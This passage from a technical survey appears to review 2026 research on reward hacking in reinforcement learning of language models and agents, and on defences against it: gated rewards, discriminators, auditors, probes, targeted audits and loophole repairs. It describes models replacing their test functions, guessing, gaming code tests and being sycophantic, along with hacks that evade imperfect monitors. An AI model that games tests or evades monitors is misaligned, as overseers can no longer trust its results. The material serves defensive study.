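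Training on the same reward would also change the model. If hacks earned 0.1 more than honest outputs on average, exponential tilting of a certain strength would raise them from 0.8 per cent to half of all outputs. If they earned 0.1 less on average, tilting of the same strength would reduce them from the same starting rate to less than 0.01 per cent.

A high hack rate doesn't show whether the margin is positive or negative either, since a model may cheat out of habit on a task where honest work would have scored better. To measure the margin, an evaluator has to score honest and hacked solutions to the same task with the same reward. The two Codex compilers are one such pair, with a margin of −44 points. In Thaman's log search task, copying the answers and searching honestly both pass, so the margin is zero, but copying takes a quarter as many tool calls.

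## Comparing ways to combine reward terms

Developers rarely train on correctness alone. They add terms for format, length, style or cost, and the formula that combines the terms can determine whether an honest output gets a higher reward than a hacked one, even if the individual scores stay the same.

### Sums, products and gated sums

A maths problem might have two reward terms. Correctness, $c$, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Brevity, $b$, ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for shorter outputs. An honest output works through the problem and has $b = 0.2$, while a hacked output is a bare guess with $b = 1$.

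A sum, $c + wb$, pays for brevity whether or not the answer is right. A product, $cb$, and a gated sum, $c(1 + wb)$, pay nothing for a wrong answer. With $w = 1$, the rewards are:

| Formula | Honest, right | Honest, wrong | Guess, wrong | Margin if the honest answer is right | Average margin if 40% of honest answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.2 | −0.40 |
| Product | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.08 |
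| Gated sum | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | +1.2 | +0.48 |

Honest attempts can fail, which makes the sum less safe than it looks when the honest answer is right. If they succeed at rate $q$ and guesses are always wrong, their average margin over guesses under the sum is $q - 0.8w$, so brevity outweighs correctness once $w$ exceeds $1.25q$. That threshold is 0.5 on a problem the model solves 40 per cent of the time and 0.05 on one it solves 4 per cent of the time.

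A very small weight doesn't solve the problem, because standard GRPO cancels the scale of score differences. When every output in a group is wrong, a weight of 0.001 pushes the model towards short answers as hard as a weight of 1 would.

The product also has a weakness, because it can reward bare guesses more than honest attempts. If 10 per cent of guesses are right, guesses average 0.10 under the product and honest attempts only 0.08. Under the gated sum, honest attempts still score higher, at 0.48 to 0.20. A short right answer scores five times as much as a long one under the product, but only 1.7 times as much under the gated sum.

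### Easy terms that pay for wrong answers

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls the sum's weakness the additive trap. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that a model can fall into it even when it starts out mostly honest. In their setting, a model can aim for a hard primary term, such as correctness, or an easy auxiliary one, such as brevity. Let $\eta$ be the chance that an output earns both terms, and $\rho$ the chance that an honest attempt earns the primary term when it doesn't earn both. With equal weights of 1, the margin is

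$$-(1-\eta)(1-\rho),$$

which is negative unless honest attempts always succeed or the two terms always go together.

In one of their simulations, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. Honest attempts are right 91 per cent of the time and the shortcut only 10 per cent, but summing the reward terms gives the shortcut an average reward of 1.10 and honest attempts 1.01. At the start, 45 per cent of the model's outputs are honest attempts and 5 per cent are shortcuts. Honest attempts become more common at first, because they score higher than outputs that receive no reward, and then the shortcut takes over. Counting the auxiliary term only when the primary one succeeds changes honest attempts' average margin over the shortcut from −0.09 to +0.81.

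The theorem covers only formulas that treat both terms alike. If the auxiliary term has weight $w$, the margin becomes $(1-\eta)(\rho - w)$, so a sum is safe when the weight is below the success rate $\rho$. In the experiments, though, lowering the weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. This is consistent with $\rho$ varying between problems and models.

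Qwen3-4B solved 22.0 per cent of problems within four attempts after training on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward, and 58.1 per cent after training on a gated combination of the two. The gated model's answers were 44 per cent shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. A smaller model trained on the sum answered "1" in eight tokens when asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, which is 4. Other models learned to write programs that exited immediately to earn a speed bonus.

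Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, saw a similar problem in an agent that searches the web to answer difficult medical questions in Chinese. When the reward gave credit for format even if the answer was wrong, the format score rose steadily but correctness oscillated without a clear upward trend. The agent had learned to give an answer, even a wrong one, before it ran out of space. They switched to a reward of 1.0 for a correct, well-formatted answer, 0.8 for a correct but badly formatted one, and 0 for anything else. Both scores then rose. They published these results only as curves, so the size of the difference is unclear.

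Lin and colleagues report that the problem occurred even when format made up only a small part of the reward, as one would expect from GRPO's insensitivity to small weights.

Gating makes the reward signal sparser. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, 66 per cent of groups of eight answers contain no right answer, and the model learns nothing from those groups under a gated reward. Lin and colleagues therefore removed questions that were too hard or too easy.

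A sum can still work if the model solves most of the problems. *TRACE* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, with a reward for the structure of its arguments. With this reward alone, the model's reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. With a length term added, the model wrote well-structured but irrelevant reasoning. Adding a reward for accuracy reduced both failures, although these were preliminary observations without published figures.

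### When the correctness check is the flaw

Gating on correctness assumes that the correctness check is hard to fool. In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle where a model can rewrite its own test, the check is the loophole. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, added a second model, called a discriminator, which estimates the probability $D$ that an output is a demonstration and not the trained model's own work. They multiplied this probability by the test result:

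$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{passes the test}] \times D.$$

Adding the two terms instead of multiplying them made little difference on a bug-fixing task, but on Countdown-Code multiplying them worked substantially better.

A worked example suggests why. Suppose honest attempts solve 20 per cent of puzzles, hacks always pass, and the discriminator gives honest outputs 0.5 and hacks 0.05:

| Formula | Honest, on average | Hack | Margin |
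|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.70 | 1.05 | −0.35 |
| Gated sum | 0.30 | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

The gated sum does worst here because hacks always pass the gate and honest attempts usually don't. With the product, a low score on either term removes the reward.

In the bug-fixing task, the tests were harder to exploit and the two terms were easier to satisfy together. The discriminator gave higher scores to small edits like those human programmers make, and such edits can also be correct. When the reward was the product of the two terms, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent and the edits stayed small. A model trained only on the test reward tended to rewrite whole programs.

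On Countdown-Code, training Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on the product of the reward terms raised its accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent, close to that of a model trained on the true reward, and it hacked about 1 per cent of the time. Models trained on the flawed test alone hacked more than 96 per cent of the time at all three KL penalty weights tested, including zero. Damani and colleagues point out that a hacked output can reuse most of an honest one's wording, so a token-by-token KL penalty hardly discourages it.

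The 1 per cent hack rate is lower than the method should achieve in theory. A tenth of the demonstrations were hacks, so a perfect discriminator would give hacks a high score whenever they made up less than a tenth of the model's passing outputs. The discriminator also trained on stored outputs from earlier in the run, which may have kept its scores for hacks low after they became rare.

This design needs plenty of demonstrations, and training two models against each other can be unstable. In a story-writing task, a discriminator that read the full stories relied heavily on their length, which made the length of the model's stories swing widely during training. Training was steadier when the discriminator read summaries instead.

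### Hard gates and soft multiplication

A reward model gives graded scores, so there is no obvious point at which a gate should open. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, avoid choosing one by multiplying the task reward by a factor that shrinks smoothly with length:

$$\hat R = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the output's length and $\bar\ell$ is the group's average. They call the method Group Relative Reward Rescaling. For maths they set $\alpha = 0.33$, so an output of average length keeps 75 per cent of its reward and an extremely short one keeps nearly all of it. A bare guess therefore pays only if it is right more than three quarters as often as an attempt of average length, a much safer ratio than in the earlier product.

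When the task reward is always 0 or 1, this formula is the same as a gated penalty. For graded rewards, Li, Lou and colleagues also tested hard gates that applied the length penalty only above a chosen score. At every threshold they tried, the hard gate led to lower task reward than GRPO without a length penalty, and to shorter answers than the original model's. The soft version matched GRPO's task reward.

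They blame the jump in reward at the threshold. Suppose the gate opens at a score of 0.7 and two outputs are each twice the average length. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the hard gate leaves a score of 0.69 unchanged but cuts 0.71 to 0.31, so the better output receives less than half as much reward. Soft multiplication gives them 0.42 and 0.43, preserving their order. The jump may not be the whole explanation, because their chat experiments used an $\alpha$ of only 0.00133, which makes it about 0.001 for an output of average length.

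| Model and test | Before training: score (tokens) | GRPO: score (tokens) | Soft multiplication: score (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 maths | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, LiveCodeBench | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard chat | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval chat | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

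The last row shows overoptimisation most clearly, because AlpacaEval corrects its scores for length. GRPO nearly tripled the length of the answers and made them worse. Arena-Hard scores aren't corrected for length, so length may account for part of GRPO's gain there. Simply adding a length penalty did badly at every weight tested, because the model quickly shortened its answers and lost task reward.

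Soft multiplication can still penalise correct outputs. If 15 of 16 outputs are correct, a correct one roughly 30 per cent longer than average gets a negative advantage at $\alpha = 0.33$, even if the problem needed the extra steps. If all 16 are correct and their lengths differ, the longest gets a negative advantage however small $\alpha$ is. Li, Lou and colleagues discard groups in which every output earns the maximum reward.

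### A gate trained against a hacker

For sycophancy or subtle cheating, a developer may have no simple rule to use as a gate. Beigi and colleagues train one in their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing. It starts with a contest between two models while the reward model stays fixed. The hacker is a language model that searches for outputs with high proxy reward. The auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability $A$ that an output is genuine. The hacker maximises

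$$R + 0.5\log A,$$

minus a KL penalty, so it loses reward when the auditor suspects it.

The auditor's examples of genuine work are answers that people preferred in the original data, checked against a measure of the task. Its examples of exploits come from the hacker, but some high-scoring hacker outputs are simply good. Beigi and colleagues filter these out by keeping only outputs that meet two conditions. The output must score higher than the preferred answer, and, in the reward model's internal activations, it must differ from the rejected answer in a different direction than the preferred answer does. They also store exploits that the auditor missed and keep training it on them so that it still detects them later.

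They then freeze the auditor and train a new model with PPO on the gated reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the severity of the gate.

Among outputs with a proxy reward above 0.85, genuine ones averaged 0.91 and exploits 0.89, a margin of 0.02. The auditor's average scores were 0.89 and 0.21. After gating, genuine outputs kept 78 to 82 per cent of their reward and exploits only 5 to 7 per cent. For an honest output with a reward of 0.95 and a hacked one with 0.93, typical values give

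$$0.95 \times 0.80 - 0.93 \times 0.06 = 0.76 - 0.06 = 0.70.$$

The gate has made the margin 35 times as large, mostly by cutting the hack's reward.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models tested, show how this affected training. The "retrained reward model" column shows results when the hacker's outputs are used to improve the reward model instead of to build a gate. This separates the benefit of the gate from that of the extra data.

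| Measure | Before PPO | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Retrained reward model | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Overlap with reference summaries | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Gaming of code tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 43.7 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
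| Held-out code tests passed (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

The gate removed most of the hacking with almost no loss in task performance, whereas the KL penalty reduced both hacking and task performance. Code gaming was still nearly five times as common as before training. Beigi and colleagues describe true performance under ordinary PPO as collapsing below the starting model's, but the held-out pass rate for coding in their main results rose from 31.6 to 37.1 per cent.

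The best severity was $\gamma = 2$ for sycophancy and length and $\gamma = 3$ for code. More severe gates reduced hacking further but also suppressed genuine behaviour. With the auditor's average scores for the pair above, the margin is 0.65 at $\gamma = 1$, 0.71 at $\gamma = 2$, 0.66 at $\gamma = 3$ and 0.53 at $\gamma = 5$. It shrinks after $\gamma = 2$ because the hack has already lost about 96 per cent of its reward by then, so a higher severity mainly reduces the honest output's reward.

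Even at the best severity, gating loses detail among honest outputs. The rank correlation between their original and gated rewards was 0.58 to 0.75, so the gate often changed which of two honest outputs scored higher. Some of those changes may be improvements, since the original ranking was also imperfect.

The design also depends heavily on the auditor's accuracy. In the high-reward range, the auditor misclassified between 4 and 9 per cent of outputs of each kind. At an error rate of 5 per cent, about 15 of the 303 high-scoring coding exploits would pass as genuine, far more than the 2 real solutions.

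Other tests suggest the auditor is less accurate than this. It ranked a genuine output above an exploit 79 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the task. These figures would be higher if the error rates had been measured on the same outputs, so the high-reward test was probably easier. Auditors also transferred poorly between some kinds of hack. An auditor trained on sycophancy cut answer length from 347 to 178 tokens, but reduced code gaming only from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent.

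Once frozen, the auditor is part of a new fixed proxy, and its errors might be exploited under enough optimisation pressure. Beigi and colleagues argue that it should hold up because the hacker was trained to evade it, while ordinary training doesn't deliberately target it. Their argument depends on how well the hacker found exploits. When they trained the hacker on the gated reward itself, the share of its outputs that were verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, and the final model's hacking rate rose from 36.4 to 39.8 per cent. Good honest answers also score well on the gated reward, so the hacker's training focused less on finding flaws.

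### Rounding scores into levels

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Discretizing Reward Models* and remove small differences in reward. They argue that reward models are oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good answers. When the task was to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both answers are correct (Farah won the men's doubles). It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year. Training can exploit whatever causes such differences.

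One method scores each answer several times with small random parts of the reward model switched off, to estimate how noisy the score is. It then groups answers whose scores are probably close and replaces each score with the rank of its group. Rewards of 0.95 and 0.93 would probably get the same rank. That helps if the hack had the slightly higher score, because GRPO could otherwise turn the tiny difference into a strong push towards the hack. If the honest output scored higher, the grouping removes a useful signal. The method also can't fix the ranking when a hack scores far above honest work.

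To test the method, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on two kinds of comparison. Most favoured answers that followed instructions correctly, and the rest favoured hedging words such as "possibly". When 20 per cent of the comparisons favoured hedging, a model trained on the raw scores filled its answers with hedges and got worse at the task. A model trained on rounded scores hedged less and kept its task performance.

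With four existing reward models, rounding improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and Viswanathan and colleagues found no significant losses in the other 14. In one of those 14, however, average accuracy on a maths test fell from 51.6 to 33.4 per cent because one run broke down. That is hard to call a tie, but the breakdown also raised the standard deviation to 28.3, so the drop did not count as significant. The researchers attribute the breakdown to a failure that also occurs with raw scores.

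The loss of detail varied by reward model. For one, the share of equally good pairs treated as ties rose from 41 to 79 per cent, but the share of unequal pairs ranked correctly fell from 97 to 83 per cent. For another, the share treated as ties rose from 42 to 53 per cent, and the share ranked correctly fell from 99 to 97 per cent. Training took about 15 per cent longer, and coarser rewards might also slow learning.

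### Penalties and the option of doing nothing

A developer can also discourage hacks by subtracting a penalty, but an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the inaction trap. In their experiments, training on penalties with no reward for finishing the task reduced success to zero in every run.

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and commits $v$ violations on average. If success adds 1 to the reward and each violation subtracts $\lambda$, the attempt's expected reward is $q - \lambda v$, while inaction gets 0. With $q = 0.1$, $v = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the attempt's expected reward is −0.15, so doing nothing scores higher even though the reward includes success. The risk of favouring inaction is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where a penalty may be the only part of the reward that differs within a group.

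Li and Shi recommend penalising specific bad actions that software can detect, and never penalising a lack of progress. They keep the reward for success and add a credit for the correct alternative to each forbidden action. They also begin training with a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour, since a credit can't reinforce something the model never does.

On command-line tasks, this recipe cut harmful actions such as deleting files from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The agent took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it hadn't become passive. Its success rate was 9.7 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent without the penalty, a difference within the variation between runs. Because success was so rare, the experiment can't show whether the penalty would hinder a more capable agent.

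## Comparing audits, penalties and repaired loopholes

Combining reward terms better helps only if at least one term distinguishes honest outputs from hacked ones. If none does, a developer can pay for a more reliable check and lower the reward of the hacks it finds, repair the loophole, or keep retraining the reward model as the outputs change.

### Penalties from perfect and imperfect monitors

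One experiment trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems. A function called run_tests checks each solution. The prompt includes the function's name, but not the fact that a model can define its own run_tests, which then replaces the real one. A correct solution earns 3.5 points, and so does a wrong solution that defines its own lenient run_tests. A wrong solution that doesn't replace the tests earns 0.5 points for its format.

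Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. It found the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps in every run. After 200 steps it hacked in 79 per cent of evaluations, even though the evaluations used different names for the test function. In another 14 per cent it solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Models trained without the loophole hardly ever hacked.

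The researchers then added monitors that flag suspected hacks. A flagged answer either loses 3 points (the penalty) or is left out of the training update (screening). The perfect monitor runs the real tests, and degraded versions of it are wrong 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The other two monitors are an AI judge and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction presenting the hack as acceptable during training and removes it afterwards. They ran each setup three times and counted a run as taken over if hacks outnumbered correct answers in any training step.

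| Intervention | Hacking after training | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitor, penalty | about 0% | above training without the loophole |
| Perfect monitor, screening | 0.9% | above training without the loophole |
| 90% accurate monitor, penalty | 15% on average, one run taken over | below the perfect monitor |
| Probe, penalty | 0% | better than with the AI judge |
| Probe, screening | one run taken over | better than with the AI judge |
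| AI judge, penalty | mostly prevented | clearly reduced |
| AI judge, screening | two runs taken over | clearly reduced |
| Inoculation prompting | partly prevented, varied widely | worst with the most protective prompt |

A detector's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it prevented hacking. The probe was right only 80 per cent of the time during training, yet its penalty prevented hacking better than that of the monitor, which was 90 per cent accurate. The AI judge was right about half the time but caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of the hacks. Its mistakes were mostly false alarms, so they harmed the model's coding more than they let hacks through. At equal accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more task performance than penalties, probably because penalising a good solution pushes the model away from good code, whereas screening it out only wastes that solution.

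Even when screening used a perfect monitor, correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in the update and sustained the habit of replacing tests. With an imperfect monitor, heavy screening leaves so few answers in the batch that a handful of missed hacks can dominate the update.

The 90 per cent accurate monitor failed to protect the run because hacks still earned more on average than failed honest attempts. A caught hack kept the 0.5 points for format and a missed one earned 3.5, so hacks averaged $0.9(0.5) + 0.1(3.5) = 0.8$ points. A failed honest attempt earned 0.5, so the honest–hacked margin on problems the model couldn't solve was still −0.3.

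More generally, let $a$ be the reward for passing, $b$ the reward for failing and $c$ the reward for a caught hack. If the monitor catches a hack with probability $q$, hacks earn less than failed attempts when

$$qc + (1-q)a < b, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{a-b}{a-c}.$$

Setting $c = b$ treats a caught hack like any other failure, so no monitor can meet the condition, because $q$ would have to exceed 1. Setting $c = 2b - a$ lowers that threshold to one half. A larger penalty also makes each false alarm more harmful.

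### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

A check that catches nearly every hack may cost too much to run on every output. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues work out how to spend a limited number of checks in GRPO. Each training step goes as follows:

1. A weak checker scores every output, giving $a$ for a pass and $b$ for a failure.
2. The software sorts the groups by how many of their outputs passed, starting with the fewest.
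3. A strong checker examines all the passes in the first group, then the next, until it has checked a fixed share of all passes in the batch. If the next group is too large for the remaining budget, a weighted coin toss decides whether to audit it.
4. Each hack it catches gets $2b - a$. All other rewards stay the same.

A group of eight outputs shows why the replacement reward matters. In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle whose test a model can rewrite, $a$ is 1.2 and $b$ is 0.2, so $2b - a$ is −0.8. Suppose four outputs are hacks that pass and four are honest attempts that fail:

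| Treatment of the four hacks | Reward: hack | Reward: honest failure | Margin | Advantage: hack | Advantage: honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| Caught, reward $b$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caught, reward $2b - a$ | −0.8 | 0.2 | +1.0 | −0.94 | +0.94 |

If the hack's reward is set to $b$, the model learns nothing from the group, so hacks in unaudited groups keep spreading with nothing to counteract them. If it is set to $2b - a$, the hack's reward is as far below the failure reward as it was above it, so the push on every output reverses direction but keeps its strength. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, any reward below $b$ would have the same effect in this group. A single LeetCode run with a milder penalty, −0.25 instead of −2.5, also suppressed hacking.

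The order of the audits depends on how much each check can change the advantage given to hacks. If the only output to pass in a group of eight is a hack, its advantage is 2.47, and one check reverses it. If seven hacks pass, each has an advantage of 0.35, and reversing them all takes seven checks. Li and colleagues prove that auditing the groups with the fewest passes first leaves the least total advantage on hacks. The proof covers designs that audit whole groups, choose them by pass count alone and give every caught hack the same reward. It also assumes that the value of a check does not rise with the number of passes, which was exactly or very nearly true in their data.

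### Results in the two environments

Li and colleagues tested this in the LeetCode environment, starting from a partly trained Qwen3-4B that hacked in 24 per cent of its training outputs. All designs in the following table used the −2.5 penalty and aimed to check a third of the passes:

| Audited outputs | Hacks in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Individual passes, chosen at random | 46–56% |
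| Whole groups, chosen at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |

The failure of random checks fits the earlier condition that half of hacks must be caught, since they caught only a third. Checking the low-pass groups first catches all the hacks where they gain most and leaves those that gain little. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 per cent of these checks found a hack, compared with 44 to 46 per cent for randomly chosen groups. This method also used about half as many checks over the whole run, because there were fewer passes to check as hacks disappeared.

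The choice between $b$ and $2b - a$ mattered as much as the choice of groups. When the strong checker always examined the eight lowest-pass groups, hacking ended at 46 per cent with $b$ and 0.04 per cent with $2b - a$. Even checking every pass left 1 to 21 per cent of outputs hacked with $b$, but $2b - a$ removed hacking in all three runs. With $b$, some correct answers still replaced the tests and kept earning full reward.

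Audits suppress hacking only if they check enough of the passes. Checking a tenth failed in two runs (40 and 45 per cent), and checking a fifth succeeded in both.

On held-out LeetCode problems, the targeted audits reduced hacking to at most 0.3 per cent but didn't detectably change accuracy compared with random group audits. In Countdown-Code, they reduced hacking and raised accuracy. With 28 per cent of passes checked, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct finished with 0.08 per cent hacks, against 50 per cent when the audited groups were chosen at random, and it solved 5.3 percentage points more held-out puzzles. That comparison used only one random seed.

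### What randomised corrections cost

Random checks can suppress hacking if each caught hack also stands in for the ones nobody checked. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues checked each pass with probability 0.28 and gave a caught hack −5.94, so that hacks averaged

$$0.28(-5.94) + 0.72(1.2) = -0.8,$$

the same as if the strong checker had examined all of them. A second method audited whole groups at random and multiplied the resulting change in their advantages by $1/0.28$, or about 3.6.

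Both methods brought hacking down to about 2 per cent or less. But in three runs each, models trained with the first method ended up solving 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer held-out puzzles than models trained with targeted audits at the same budget, and models trained with the second solved 8.0 to 11.5 points fewer. Letting the models finish answers that had hit the length limit hardly changed the difference.

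Li and colleagues also trained models with full audits to test whether the second method's losses came from its target or its randomness. The second method's update matches the full-audit update on average. The models trained with full audits came within about two points of those trained with targeted audits, which used only 28 per cent as many checks, so the target was not the problem. In the one run that tested auditing low-pass groups more often, the second method recovered 6.8 of its lost points. Li and colleagues couldn't identify which part of the randomness causes the losses.

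The first method also fails under ordinary GRPO. If one of the four hacks in the group of eight is caught and gets −5.94, its advantage is −2.42. But the penalty also lowers the group's average, so the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each and the honest failures only +0.17. For this reason, Li and colleagues ran the method without dividing by the standard deviation. In a test with the division, hacking remained at 19 per cent.

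These experiments lasted only 40 steps and used small models that already hacked the reward. In both environments, the strong checker was easy to run and close to perfect. Real developers are unlikely to have such a checker.

### Hacks that escape the penalty

An imperfect penalty can favour violations that go undetected over those it catches.

The LeetCode experiment gives some support for this objection. In runs where hacking took over despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. It changed little in the other runs. In one run with the AI judge, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was usually wrong. Too few runs failed in this way to show that the models learned evasion, but training can produce evasion without any intent. If long hacks escape detection more often, they receive more reward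 on average and become more common.

Targeted audits are less exposed because they choose what to check by counting passes, so rewording a hack doesn't help it avoid the strong checker. A model could in theory confine its hacks to easy problems, where most outputs pass and audits are rare, but this didn't happen. On a held-out set, models trained with targeted audits tried to replace the tests in 0.02 per cent of answers to the easiest third of problems and 0.19 per cent of answers to the hardest third.

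This answers the objection only for hacks that the strong checker can recognise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a checker with blind spots would push the model towards the hacks it misses, and they didn't test such a checker.

A harsher penalty doesn't reliably make up for missed hacks either. With a tenth of passes checked and a penalty of −11.5, hacking dropped to 2 per cent about halfway through the run, then rose to 10 per cent by the end. When training continued, it reached 45 per cent within ten more steps. Under GRPO, even a very large penalty has a limited effect on an output's advantage, and it has no effect in unaudited groups.

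### Closing exploits one by one

Repairing the environment removes the need to detect hacking, since trying to exploit a closed loophole earns no reward whether or not anyone notices. Thaman's harder-to-exploit environments, for example, prevented most exploits. Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) made such repairs routine in *StoreBench*. Their environment is a simulated online clothes shop that an AI agent runs for 30 to 365 days. Growth in the shop's net assets makes up 70 per cent of the score, reliable service 20 per cent and attendance 10 per cent.

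They looked for exploits in 756 early trials and in the code, and found several ways to score well while running the shop badly:

- An agent that quit after 5 of 60 periods still got full marks for attendance, because the score counted only the periods it had played.
- Ending the episode cancelled all open orders without a fine. In 478 trials, the agent shed at least five obligations in this way.
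- Refunding 80 per cent of a customer's money earned as much credit for service as refunding all of it.
- Demand depended on the median price of all sizes, including those out of stock, so a shop could list a cheap size it didn't have and charge more for the rest.

For each exploit, they changed the simulation's rules and added an automatic test that fails if the loophole reopens. They also added the exploit to a scripted "exploiter" policy, which replays every catalogued exploit whenever they recalibrate the benchmark.

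Some of the repairs raised the reward for honest work instead. A rounding error made the payment system refuse full refunds while accepting partial ones. Because of another bug, refunds paid in instalments didn't count, even when the customer eventually got everything back. Both bugs shrank the margin by lowering the reward for honest work, and a search for cheating alone would probably have missed them.

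After the repairs, the exploiter averaged 0.04. Three honest scripted policies averaged 0.46, 0.64 and 0.76, so they now beat it by 0.42 to 0.72. Even a policy that attends every period and otherwise does nothing scores 0.10.

The exploiter scores low partly by design, because Raghuvanshi and colleagues accept a task only once the exploiter scores below every honest policy. The exploiter also uses only exploits that they have already closed, so it can show that an old loophole has reopened, but it can't detect loopholes nobody has found.

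Two further results are weak evidence about undiscovered exploits. On one task with a pass mark of 0.72, 300 episodes of random search reached at most 0.21, and 300 of hill climbing reached 0.40. Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B in the environment with GRPO, which raised its average score on other tasks from 0.14 to 0.37. Much of the gain came from real work, namely shipping orders on time and handling returns. But training lasted only 36 steps and left the model far below the best honest policy, so it put little pressure on the score.

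### An exploit that appeared after the search

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) shows that searching automatically for a good reward doesn't protect against unknown exploits either. The agents had to complete small grid-world tasks, such as fetching a key to open a door. Besides the task reward, they got bonuses for seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, and opening or closing a door. Each bonus came from satisfying an artificial need, like hunger, and equalled the drop in total need.

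Metoyer used 1,560 training runs to search for the settings of these needs that helped agents learn best. On a task outside the search, agents given the chosen reward succeeded 46 per cent of the time, averaged over training, compared with 0.4 per cent for agents given only the task reward.

Metoyer then added an action that sets every need to zero and trained new agents on one of the original tasks. Average success over training fell from 83 to 14 per cent, and the number of agents that learned the task fell from all 20 to 4. Agents with only the task reward had averaged 29 per cent in a separate comparison, so the bonus was probably worse than no bonus when the exploit was available.

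Agents collected an average bonus of 0.637 per episode with the reset and 0.592 without it, out of a possible 0.640. The margin on the bonus alone was small, at about −0.045. Completing the task still earned its own reward, and an agent could have pressed reset once and then gone for the key.

The loss of guidance is a more likely explanation for the collapse than the extra reward. In the chosen settings, the needs for picking up, dropping and opening never refill. After one reset, fetching the key no longer earns a bonus, so the agent has to discover the rest of the task without help. Late in training, the agents pressed reset on 7.9 per cent of steps, less than the 14.3 per cent expected from random choice among seven actions, and their choices were still fairly random. It therefore seems more likely that they never learned the task than that they were pursuing the exploit.

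Metoyer tested one searched reward on one task, with a reset that carried no penalty. But the mechanism is general, because a search can't reject a reward for failing in a situation that never arises during the search. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used to choose a reward. StoreBench's exploiter does something similar for evaluation, and both approaches cover only exploits that someone has thought of.

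### Reward models that keep learning

A learned reward model has no finite list of loopholes to close. Averaging several models reduces only the errors they don't share, so another option is to retrain the reward model on the outputs that currently exploit it.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, tried this with a video generator, using a reward model that scores unfinished videos in the generator's internal representation. When they trained the generator only on the score from a fixed reward model, the score approached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos were blurred by update 15 and had collapsed by update 100.

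Continued training on real videos slowed the damage but did not stop it. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while the share of videos with substantial motion fell from 68 to 28 per cent. The reward model scored real videos, which can stand in for honest outputs, 0.12 below generated ones at the start and 0.24 below them at the end.

Retraining the reward model didn't prevent the failure on its own. When Su and colleagues updated it on the generator's latest outputs but pushed the generator towards a fixed high score, the share of videos with motion first rose to between 84 and 90 per cent, then fell below 20 per cent as nearly static videos became the new hack. Consistency from frame to frame improved, so someone watching only that measure would have mistaken the failure for progress.

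CORE therefore adds several restraints. The reward model learns to prefer good real videos to both generated videos and poor real ones, so it can't succeed just by recognising what looks artificial. The reward stops influencing the generator once its video scores as high as a real video for the same prompt, which happened on 44 per cent of steps. Another term keeps generated videos close to real ones in the reward model's internal features. These restraints limit how hard the generator can optimise the score, which may matter as much as the retraining.

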